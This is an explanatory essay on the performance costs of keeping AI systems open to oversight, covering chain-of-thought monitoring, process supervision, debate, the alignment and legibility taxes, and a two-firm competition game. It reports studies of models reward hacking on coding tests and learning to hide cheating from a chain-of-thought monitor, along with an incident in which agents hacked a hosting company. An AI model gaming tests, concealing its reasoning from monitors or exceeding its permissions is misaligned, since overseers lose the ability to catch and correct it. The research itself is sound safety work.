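# Will competing AI developers accept worse performance to keep their systems open to oversight?

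## What oversight costs and why developers might refuse to pay

Oversight of an AI system means that people, or monitoring software working for them, can follow what the system does closely enough to catch errors and harmful actions. For today's language models, much of this work consists of reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, which a person or another model can do. Keeping that reasoning readable and its steps checkable can make a system less accurate, slower, more expensive or later to market. These losses are the *oversight performance cost*. A few companies are competing to sell the most capable systems, and their governments are competing too, so whether developers will accept these losses is an open question.

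### How a reasoning model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, describes how developers build a model in stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text and other data over weeks or months. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

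Reasoning models have had extra training of this sort so that they work through a problem before answering it. The text they write for themselves as they work is the *chain of thought*. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until it meets the grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately gives the wrong answer, a sugar cube. The reasoning model goes through the clues, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rules out the pencil and candle because they have little to do with height or drowning, and settles on the coffee bean. The chain of thought lets a reader see why the model chose that answer, but the extra text uses computing power every time someone asks a question.

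The Chinese company DeepSeek described the training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, worked on questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark. For each question the model produced 16 responses. A response earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format, and the algorithm then compared each response with the rest of its group:

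advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer, which is worth one point. The four then score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, and training makes responses like the four more likely. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a lucky guess scores as high as a sound proof. This is called *outcome-based training*. It raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's responses grew longer as it began rechecking its own work.

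DeepSeek deliberately left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of thought might limit the model. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This is a small example of giving up some performance for reasoning that is easier to oversee, although DeepSeek did it to please readers rather than to catch a misbehaving model.

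Readable reasoning matters for safety because models of the usual design, the transformer, need it to solve hard problems. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a token (a word or a piece of one). When a long calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results to carry them back to the bottom of the stack, so its written reasoning, or chain of thought, serves as its working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, argued that developers should take advantage of this. An automated monitor can read the chain and flag an intention to misbehave, and models have written things like "Let's hack" there.

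They also thought this opportunity was fragile. Further outcome-based training might move the model's written reasoning away from ordinary English, since nothing rewards the model for keeping to it. New designs might let a model reason at length internally, without writing anything down (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has since proved harder to monitor than its predecessor). Even a readable chain of thought may leave out the reasoning a monitor most needs.

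### Checking answers and checking steps

An outcome check covers only the result, such as whether a number is right or a program passes its tests, while a process check covers the steps that led there. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes much the same distinction in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* between "output-focused" and "process-focused" verification. Carlsmith thinks large parts of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, come down to coping with changes in how far one can rely on the output alone. For example, it is harder to confirm that a program has no hidden back door than to confirm that it runs.

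An outcome check passes any solution with the right final answer, even if a step in it is wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports how often this happened with language models trained at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. Some models got feedback on the final answer and others on the steps, and people then read the solutions. The two groups got about equally many final answers wrong (23.5% against 22.3% in the simplest comparison). But the models that learned directly from final answers had a faulty step in at least 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. The human ratings were noisy, so the exact gap is uncertain.

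Six months later, a study found that checking each step of a model's work could also improve accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models trained at OpenAI to score another model's work. One learned from final answers. The other learned from individual steps that people had marked as positive, negative or neutral. It scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step lowered the whole score. Each reward model then chose among 100 attempts at each question from recent mathematics and science exams. The step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one. Oversight did not reduce accuracy here, but it required some 800,000 human labels, whereas a program could grade final answers for almost nothing.

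It is not clear that process checks make a system worse, but developers still don't use them everywhere. DeepSeek considered reward models that score outcomes and reward models that score steps for its reasoning tasks. It used neither, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes and because retraining the scorer takes a lot of computing power. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards outcomes alone, and feedback on steps can cause problems, including instability and needlessly long solutions.

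Korbak and colleagues warn that a developer who rewards a model for how its reasoning looks may get reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects how the model reached its decision. Money spent on process checks in training could then leave the monitor with worse evidence. The researchers do not claim this always happens, and they allow that some supervision of the steps might make models reason more safely, so the trade-off is unsettled.

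### Debate and iterated amplification

Human labellers can check school mathematics because they can do it themselves. Two 2018 proposals from OpenAI dealt with the harder case, in which the system's work is beyond the ability of the person judging it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or hear every argument about every destination. The method depends on the empirical claim that "it is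 harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and a weak judge can supervise a much stronger debater. In a first experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Iterated amplification divides the work instead. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer on its own. As the model improves, so do the combined answers used to train it. In tests on five algorithmic puzzles, the model learned almost as fast as with ordinary training on known correct answers, using about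 twice the computation per question. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiment did not test whether people can break up real problems this way.

Both proposals were designed with competition in mind from the start. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be about as strong as AI trained without safety measures, and in everyday use a system trained by debate can give its answer without debating. Amplification likewise discards the decomposition after training, and the finished model may solve the problem in a quite different way. This keeps running costs down, but the user gets no steps to check unless somebody pays to produce them again.

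Engineers later adopted similar techniques for a different reason, to get better answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the system often returns the majority's final answer. There may be no outside judge. Reasoning models decompose tasks, as Bengio and colleagues describe, but the model chooses the pieces and need not choose ones that a person could verify separately. R1-Zero learned a form of self-critique, rechecking its work, because this led to more correct answers. Taking the most common answer from a batch of its attempts raised its AIME score further, from 77.9% to 86.7%, but this method returns a wrong answer when most of the attempts contain the same mistake.

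A developer who wants oversight from these techniques has to add back a judge independent of the system and steps that the judge can check, both of which the accuracy versions leave out. The developer would have to pay for these additions, and the judge may be the expensive part. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges move towards the truth despite their prior beliefs, and that weighted voting among several of them raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When weaker language models did the judging, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings and could lower accuracy. If that result holds up, a developer who replaces the human judge with a cheap model would save money but lose what made the debate useful.

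### The alignment tax

Researchers use *alignment tax* to mean any extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building it without that effort. The oversight performance cost is one example. Another is the loss of usefulness when a model refuses legitimate requests out of caution, though those refusals don't help anyone see how the model works.

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, sorted these costs into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. One type, the performance tax, is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in reversed most of the drop. Leike proposed measuring such a loss by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the aligned model always has to answer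 twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%.

A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, in the form of researchers' time, computing and pay for human labellers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this tax for InstructGPT came to 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model is released. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the same saving for models whose work people struggle to evaluate, because those will need new methods.

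These taxes can move in opposite directions. Lightman and colleagues' step labels imposed a heavy development tax but a negative performance tax, since accuracy went up. InstructGPT had a similar result, as most customers preferred it to plain models of the same size. In one comparison, human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

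According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano, a co-author of both 2018 proposals, distinguishes between getting companies and governments to pay the tax and reducing it. Reducing it could mean improving the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use. Commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described part of policy work as improving the ability to pay.

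Christiano's own research aimed to reduce the alignment tax. *Desiderata for AI alignment* counts a method as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful, because a developer that adopts an uncompetitive method alone would lose ground to others willing to accept more risk. Yet Christiano also expects society to give up some efficiency for reliable alignment, and thinks that the more it must give up, the harder it will be to coordinate. On this view, reducing the tax also makes it easier to find people who will accept what remains.

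### Affording it, wanting it, and facing a rival

Developers that won't accept worse performance to keep their systems open to oversight may be unable to absorb the loss, may not want to, or may be willing to if their rivals did the same. People often confuse these possibilities, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

Affording the cost is a matter of budgets, and the known figures are not ruinous. OpenAI did pay for InstructGPT. Where a company uses a system internally and does not sell it, Leike's arithmetic allows for startling rates. Suppose that AI systems do the alignment work for each new model, and that without any tax this work would come to 1% of the new model's development cost. A tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a company might well bear. (The sum goes wrong if each generation's tax compounds the last one's.)

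Even a developer with no competitors might refuse to accept worse performance for the sake of oversight. Leike points out that a less capable model is worth less to customers, and that each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. A developer's *willingness to pay* is the largest oversight performance cost it will accept before it drops the check. This presumably depends on how much the developer thinks it gains from the check, and a monitor that has never caught anything is hard to justify.

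Competition may also make developers unwilling to accept worse performance. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, particularly for models that other companies build into their own software, because those companies can easily switch suppliers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways. Christiano worries that a country would likewise risk falling behind a less careful competitor if it handicapped its own AI industry for the sake of caution.

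The right remedy depends on why a company refuses. A company that would accept worse performance for the sake of oversight, but fears that its competitors won't, needs an agreement or a law to assure it that they will. That assurance does little for a company that sees no value in oversight. If the rules require oversight, that company will look for the least it can do to comply. Outsiders will find the two hard to tell apart, because either may release a model that is harder to interpret and blame competition.

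## How much accuracy, speed and computing power oversight takes

Leike guessed that a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, which gives a rough yardstick for what researchers have measured. Most of the measurements come from OpenAI, and most involve small tasks or outdated models.

### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only right answers. Accuracy rose, as expected, but the written solutions got longer, went through the same problem in several ways and, late in training, became largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions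 as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The team's remedy was a game between two models. A large *prover* writes solutions, and a *verifier* with about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training computation estimates whether they are correct. The team hoped that if a weak model could check a solution, a person in a hurry could too.

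Each round starts by training the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover is then trained to write solutions that the verifier accepts as correct. These should be right when the prover is in its "helpful" role and wrong when it is in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that worked in one round tend to fail in later ones.

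In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gets Shawna's age right but then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A third-round solution has correct arithmetic but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so the father comes out at 75. A reader has to go back to the question to notice the mistake.

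The reward that worked best depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem:

s = verifier's score for this solution − average score for the batch

reward = s if s is above zero and the solution suits the role; −s if s is above zero and it doesn't; −1 if s is zero or below

A correct solution in the helpful role therefore receives a reward of −1 if the small verifier model rates it less convincing than average. This probably causes some of the lost accuracy, because training discourages correct solutions that the verifier cannot check.

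After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover's accuracy had also improved a good deal, but only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the less readable model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a *legibility tax*.

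They also thought they might have overstated it, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof. A model could instead reason freely and leave a second model to write up the result. Kim and Lee later tried this on a small scale and lost almost no accuracy. The comparison also depends on when training stops, since the accuracy-only model was more legible earlier on. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, with much smaller models, produced a larger gap, 22.3% against 57.0%. They suspect that part of it arose because their prover could not reason before writing its proof.

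The tax may also depend on how much less capable the verifier is than the prover, the model it checks. Kirchner and colleagues got similar results with verifiers that had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Badly chosen training settings might explain both failures. But if the smallest verifier failed because of its size, that is a bad sign for oversight by people, who will not get more capable each time the models do.

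### Legibility in released models

School arithmetic is very different from the work companies sell AI models to do. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) looked for the same trade-off in 12 openly available reasoning models, using 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

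Their main measure, *transfer utility*, is how much a strong model's reasoning helps a much weaker one. The weak model reads the first few percent of a chain of reasoning that led to a right answer and tries to finish the problem, then tries again with longer and longer portions until it has read the whole chain. The score is its average accuracy over these attempts. Reasoning will score badly if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in.

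More accurate models tended to score lower for transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but came 11th out of 12. A small model monitoring for mathematics solutions that had gone wrong naturally also did worse on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning than on that of the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, 0.63 on GPT-OSS-20B's and 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's.

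The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy GPT-OSS-120B would lose if its makers trained it to spell out more steps, because the 12 models come from different companies and differ in size and training data. There are also exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the four most accurate models and had the highest transfer utility, while Magistral-Small had middling accuracy and the lowest transfer utility. On the science questions, the link between transfer utility and successful monitoring disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suspect that the small monitors didn't know enough science.

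Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their makers show only summaries of the reasoning, and they did not test human readers. Their clearest finding about computing power may be that helpful reasoning is long. Transfer utility rose with length (a correlation of 0.68). Three high scorers, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, averaged roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per chain, while Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. A developer might therefore keep both accuracy and legibility by having its model generate more text.

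### Buying monitorability with computing power

OpenAI studied a trade-off of this kind in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025). *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. The paper describes 13 evaluations that measure it in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected its answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took or predict that it cheated.

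The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies two rates:

monitorability score = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it correctly leaves alone

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

The researchers trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on science, mathematics and programming tests. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a large model does more computation for each token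 it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of computing power per token and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens to do as well, for a total of 16,000 units. A developer that chooses the smaller model uses 60% more computing power to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. Even if the smaller model generates tokens three times as fast, the customer waits about 2.7 times as long, and the monitor has eight times as much text to read.

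A competitor with 16,000 units could instead let the large model write 1,600 tokens and probably get a better answer than either model gave before. So at the same budget, choosing the small model means giving up some ability. OpenAI calls this a *monitorability tax* and describes it as a small loss of capability in exchange for much higher monitorability. It didn't account for waiting time, though it acknowledged that this could affect a company's choice. It also trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

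Some results suggest that performance and oversight can improve together. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, which also helps them solve harder problems. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. The researchers acknowledged that much larger runs might still reduce it.

They also tried a way to get more evidence with less computing power. They asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning that came before its reply. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Letting the monitor read only the reply helped less, since the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. A developer could ask such questions only in suspicious cases and use no extra computing power on the rest.

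A developer can only weigh these tradeoffs if it notices when a design change makes reasoning harder to read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer a simple test. A language model rates whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether the chain contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers intend the test for ordinary reasoning and recommend separate tests for models that deliberately evade a monitor.

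### The gain from training on the chain of thought

Developers also give up performance for the sake of oversight when they forgo a useful training method. In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, described a method that improved a model's performance but then made monitoring it ineffective. The research began because one of OpenAI's most advanced models was cheating on programming tasks during training. It had learned, for instance, to exit the test program early so that some tests never ran.

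The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, look for such cheating. It caught 95% of the two most common cheats when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions. With the chain of thought, it also raised slightly more false alarms, by the researchers' rough count. The chain of thought contained valuable evidence, as the monitored model sometimes wrote there openly that it would "fudge" a solution.

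The team tested whether training could penalize such thoughts, using a less advanced model and tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests, which was easy to detect afterwards. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests, and another for passing them without being flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought. The second version wrote more honest solutions and cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and by the end of training the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

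This happens because the model earns the same reward whether it solves the problem or cheats without writing about it. Both pass the tests without alerting the monitor, so training strengthens both. Cheating that the model does write about earns nothing and becomes rarer. The cheating that remains is mostly the kind the monitor misses, so the absence of an alert is no longer strong evidence that the model didn't cheat.

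These cheats were simple and needed little planning, and the monitor could not see the model's actions. A complicated cheat might be hard to carry out without some written reasoning. But Baker and colleagues expected models to get better at cheating without it, since larger models can do more without writing anything down.

Early in training, the model trained with the penalty solved more problems honestly than the ordinary model and cheated no more. The researchers also tested both models with the monitor rejecting suspicious answers, so the ordinary model benefited from it too. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate of cheating that got past the monitor began to climb for the penalized model but stayed low for the ordinary one.

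A developer who could see that moment coming would stop there and keep the gain. The researchers could see it because they had built tasks with a reliable test for cheating, but most real work has no such test. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accept somewhat weaker models or answers that cost more to produce. A competitor who ignored this advice would, for a while, have a better model and a monitor that flagged less cheating, and its customers would have no obvious reason to complain.

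### Process supervision

OpenAI's 2023 study of step-by-step checking seems to show the opposite. Lightman and colleagues called their gain in accuracy a "negative alignment tax". Their reward model trained on individual steps picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 competition mathematics problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. Its lead over the model trained on final answers grew with the number of attempts, so the benefit is greatest for a developer willing to use the computing power needed to generate many of them.

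The researchers pointed out that the comparison was flawed because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the answer-trained one had about ten times as many. They then ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model stood in for the human labellers and every new reward model learned from identical solutions. Step-by-step feedback still gave better results, though the advantage varied by subject. On recent calculus exams, the step-trained model scored 86.7% and the answer-trained model 68.9%, but on the harder American mathematics competitions the step-trained model led by only 53.2% to 49.1%.

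Labels were the main expense. The team collected nearly 1.1 million and kept about 800,000 after discarding unfinished work and labels used for quality control. At an assumed 25 cents each, the labels they kept would cost $200,000. *DeepSeek-R1* reports spending $202,000 on computing time for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Labels on that scale could therefore double the cost of such a run, though they would add little to the whole cost of developing a leading model. Developers can lower the labeling cost by choosing which solutions to label. In the smaller experiment, concentrating on convincing wrong answers made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

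*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts two more basic reasons DeepSeek rejected reward models that score steps, besides retraining costs and the risk of exploitation. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. School mathematics largely avoids both problems, but planning a piece of software may not divide into steps that anyone can mark right or wrong.

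When DeepSeek trained a model using a learned scorer for helpfulness, the model exploited the scorer, and its scores rose while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used learned rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. This is only indirect evidence against process supervision, because the scorer judged answers rather than reasoning steps.

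These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of a step scorer. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek was deciding what to use in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn how to earn high scores for bad steps. The negative tax reported in 2023 therefore applies to selecting solutions in mathematics. It doesn't show that process supervision would avoid a tax in large-scale training, nor do DeepSeek's reasons show that it would make a model less accurate.

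A crude rule can avoid some of these problems. The reward DeepSeek used to stop R1 mixing languages counts words, so no scorer has to be retrained. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. It makes the reasoning easier to read but doesn't check whether it is true.

### Judges, debates and checked subtasks

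Debate and decomposition need extra calls to a model, and some of those calls have to wait for others. If two debaters speak three times each and a judge then decides, one question takes seven calls. When the debaters take turns, all seven calls happen in sequence. If they write their statements at the same time in each round, the calls finish in four stages, but the total computation is about the same. Each new call also has to read what came before, so computation grows faster than the length of the debate.

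Answering a question by splitting it into five parts can take 12 calls: one to divide it, five to answer the parts, five to check the answers and one to combine them. If the parts are independent, the system can answer them all at once and then check them all at once, so the delay is four stages. If each part depends on the one before, the delay is 12 stages. The early amplification experiment doubled computation without separately checking every part.

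Rejected answers increase the computing power a system uses, because the model has to try again. If a monitor rejects half of a model's answers at random, the system needs two attempts on average, and if it rejects nine in ten, the system needs ten. Even at the higher rate, a system limited to 32 attempts would fail to produce an acceptable answer only about 3% of the time. Real rejections are less random. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts, and halfway through training the ordinary model often used all of them without producing an answer the monitor accepted. It had learned to cheat, and to write that it was cheating, so consistently that trying again helped little.

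The checker itself can use little computing power. Lightman and colleagues' scorer reads a whole solution in a single pass through the network, while the model that wrote it needed a pass for every token. A monitor that reasons before it decides uses more, and OpenAI found that monitors generally improved when they were larger or reasoned for longer. A developer can therefore easily save money by making the oversight worse. In Baker and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was good at catching a stronger model's cheating, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught much less.

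Human judges are slower still. At 45 seconds per solution, the limit in the prover-verifier study, one person could check 640 solutions in an eight-hour day without a break. Checking a million answers a day would take more than 1,500 people, and 45 seconds is too short to check much that is harder than school arithmetic. People can realistically check only a sample, or the cases that an automated monitor passes on to them. Checking answers after they have gone out avoids delaying the customer, but it may come too late to stop a harmful action.

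The table compares how much oversight reduces accuracy and speed and how much computing power it adds. The judgments about whether these effects grow as models become more capable are tentative, because few of the studies measured the same effect across models of increasing ability.

| Kind of cost | Best evidence | Does it grow with capability? | Measured at frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 60% for legible solutions against 80% for correctness-only training, on school mathematics (Kirchner and colleagues; figures from Kim and Lee) | Possibly, if models improve and their checkers don't | Unmeasured |
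| Inference computing | A small model reasoning at length roughly matches a large one reasoning briefly, but uses more computing power (OpenAI) | Probably, since larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down | Unclear; OpenAI trained a family of models for the study |
| Delay | No direct measurement in these studies; longer reasoning and sequential checks both add to it | Probably, if harder tasks need longer reasoning and more checks | Unmeasured |
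| Forgone training gain | More honest solutions to programming tasks, until the model learned to hide its cheating (Baker and colleagues) | Unknown; hiding may become easier | Unmeasured; the experiment used a less advanced model |

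## How a developer decides, alone and against a rival

A developer that knows how much oversight reduces performance still has to decide whether to accept the loss. Redwood Research, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the simplest account of that decision in its essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, making a system safer makes it less useful, and the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, its "safety budget". It chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, and stops when the budget is used up.

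Suppose a developer will let safety measures slow its work by at most 5% in total (all numbers here are invented). An automated monitor would slow it by 1% and prevent 30 of the 100 incidents it expects. Having people review a sample of the system's work would slow it by another 3% and prevent another 20. Switching to a smaller model with more readable reasoning would slow it by another 10% and prevent another 40. The developer adopts the monitor and the reviews but not the smaller model, even though the smaller model would prevent more incidents than either of the other measures. To get the developer to adopt all three, someone would have to reduce the slowdown from the smaller model to 1% or persuade the developer to accept a total slowdown of 14%.

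A developer might behave like this because it shares safety researchers' worries but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Or it might worry less but make concessions to people who worry more, such as valuable employees who could quit. In both cases, somebody who understands the risks picks the measures, so the budget goes to the most effective ones.

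Getting better at building AI can make a developer in a hurry more careful. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the one before, a faster developer will give up more of its speed for safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weak in practice, because advances spread to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

The model works badly when the pressure on a developer comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. If employees with poorly considered opinions are complaining, the company will adopt whatever most easily quiets them. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. Lawmakers have to name the required measures in advance and choose ones that an inspector can verify. The choice of measure then depends on how easy it is to explain, who happens to like it and whether outsiders can check it,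 as well as on how much the developer gives up. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be the more important ones. Readable reasoning might do well under such pressure, since a company can easily show samples of it to an assessor. But the samples would look just as good if the written reasoning didn't reflect how the AI reached its answers.

### What the firm gets back

Some of the benefits of oversight, such as debugging, go to the developer that carries it out. For instance, the cheating that OpenAI's researchers found on programming tasks exposed a flaw in the tests. A developer that finds such a flaw can fix it before spending more on training that rewards cheating, and can avoid selling customers a coding model that has learned to fake success.

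Readable records also help a company work out what went wrong after an incident. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August 2026 of OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. If agents left no messages or reasoning that a person could follow, investigators would have to infer the plan from the actions alone.

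Oversight may also win customers. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the market for American and Chinese models in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Taboga points out that banks, healthcare providers, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, systems they can audit and a supplier they can hold liable. For many of them, these matter more than a model's ability. But such an audit may have little to do with a model's reasoning, so a developer can satisfy these customers and still stop monitoring that reasoning.

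Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why such rewards may be too small. Customers pay more for a safer product only if they can tell it is safer, and a buyer can't inspect a neural network, just as an airline passenger can't inspect the flight software. Some of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who never bought it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Drug companies would also gain from rushing to market, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

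### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how a rival can change the decision of a firm that would otherwise choose oversight. All the numbers are invented. Two equal firms each earn 50 from a generation of models, before four possible adjustments:

- Oversight costs the firm that keeps it k = 4.
- A firm that keeps oversight while its rival drops it loses m = 10 in sales to the rival.
- A firm that drops oversight expects to lose d = 6 through incidents.
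- Those incidents cost the other firm e = 6, for example because the public loses trust in AI generally.

The table gives firm A's earnings first in each pair.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 46, 46 | 30, 54 |
| A drops oversight | 54, 30 | 38, 38 |

Without a rival, firm A would compare 50 − 4 = 46 with 50 − 6 = 44 and keep oversight. With a rival, it has to consider what the rival might do:

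if B keeps oversight, A keeps it when 50 − k > 50 + m − d

if B drops oversight, A keeps it when 50 − k − m − e > 50 − d − e

Both lines simplify to the same condition for keeping oversight, k + m < d. Here k + m is 14 and d is 6, so A does better by 8 if it drops oversight, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop oversight and end up with 38 each. If both had kept it, they would have had 46 each. Keeping oversight is better for the pair whenever 50 − k is more than 50 − d − e, which simplifies to k < d + e. Here k is 4 and d + e is 12, so both firms would prefer that both keep oversight, even though each will choose to drop it.

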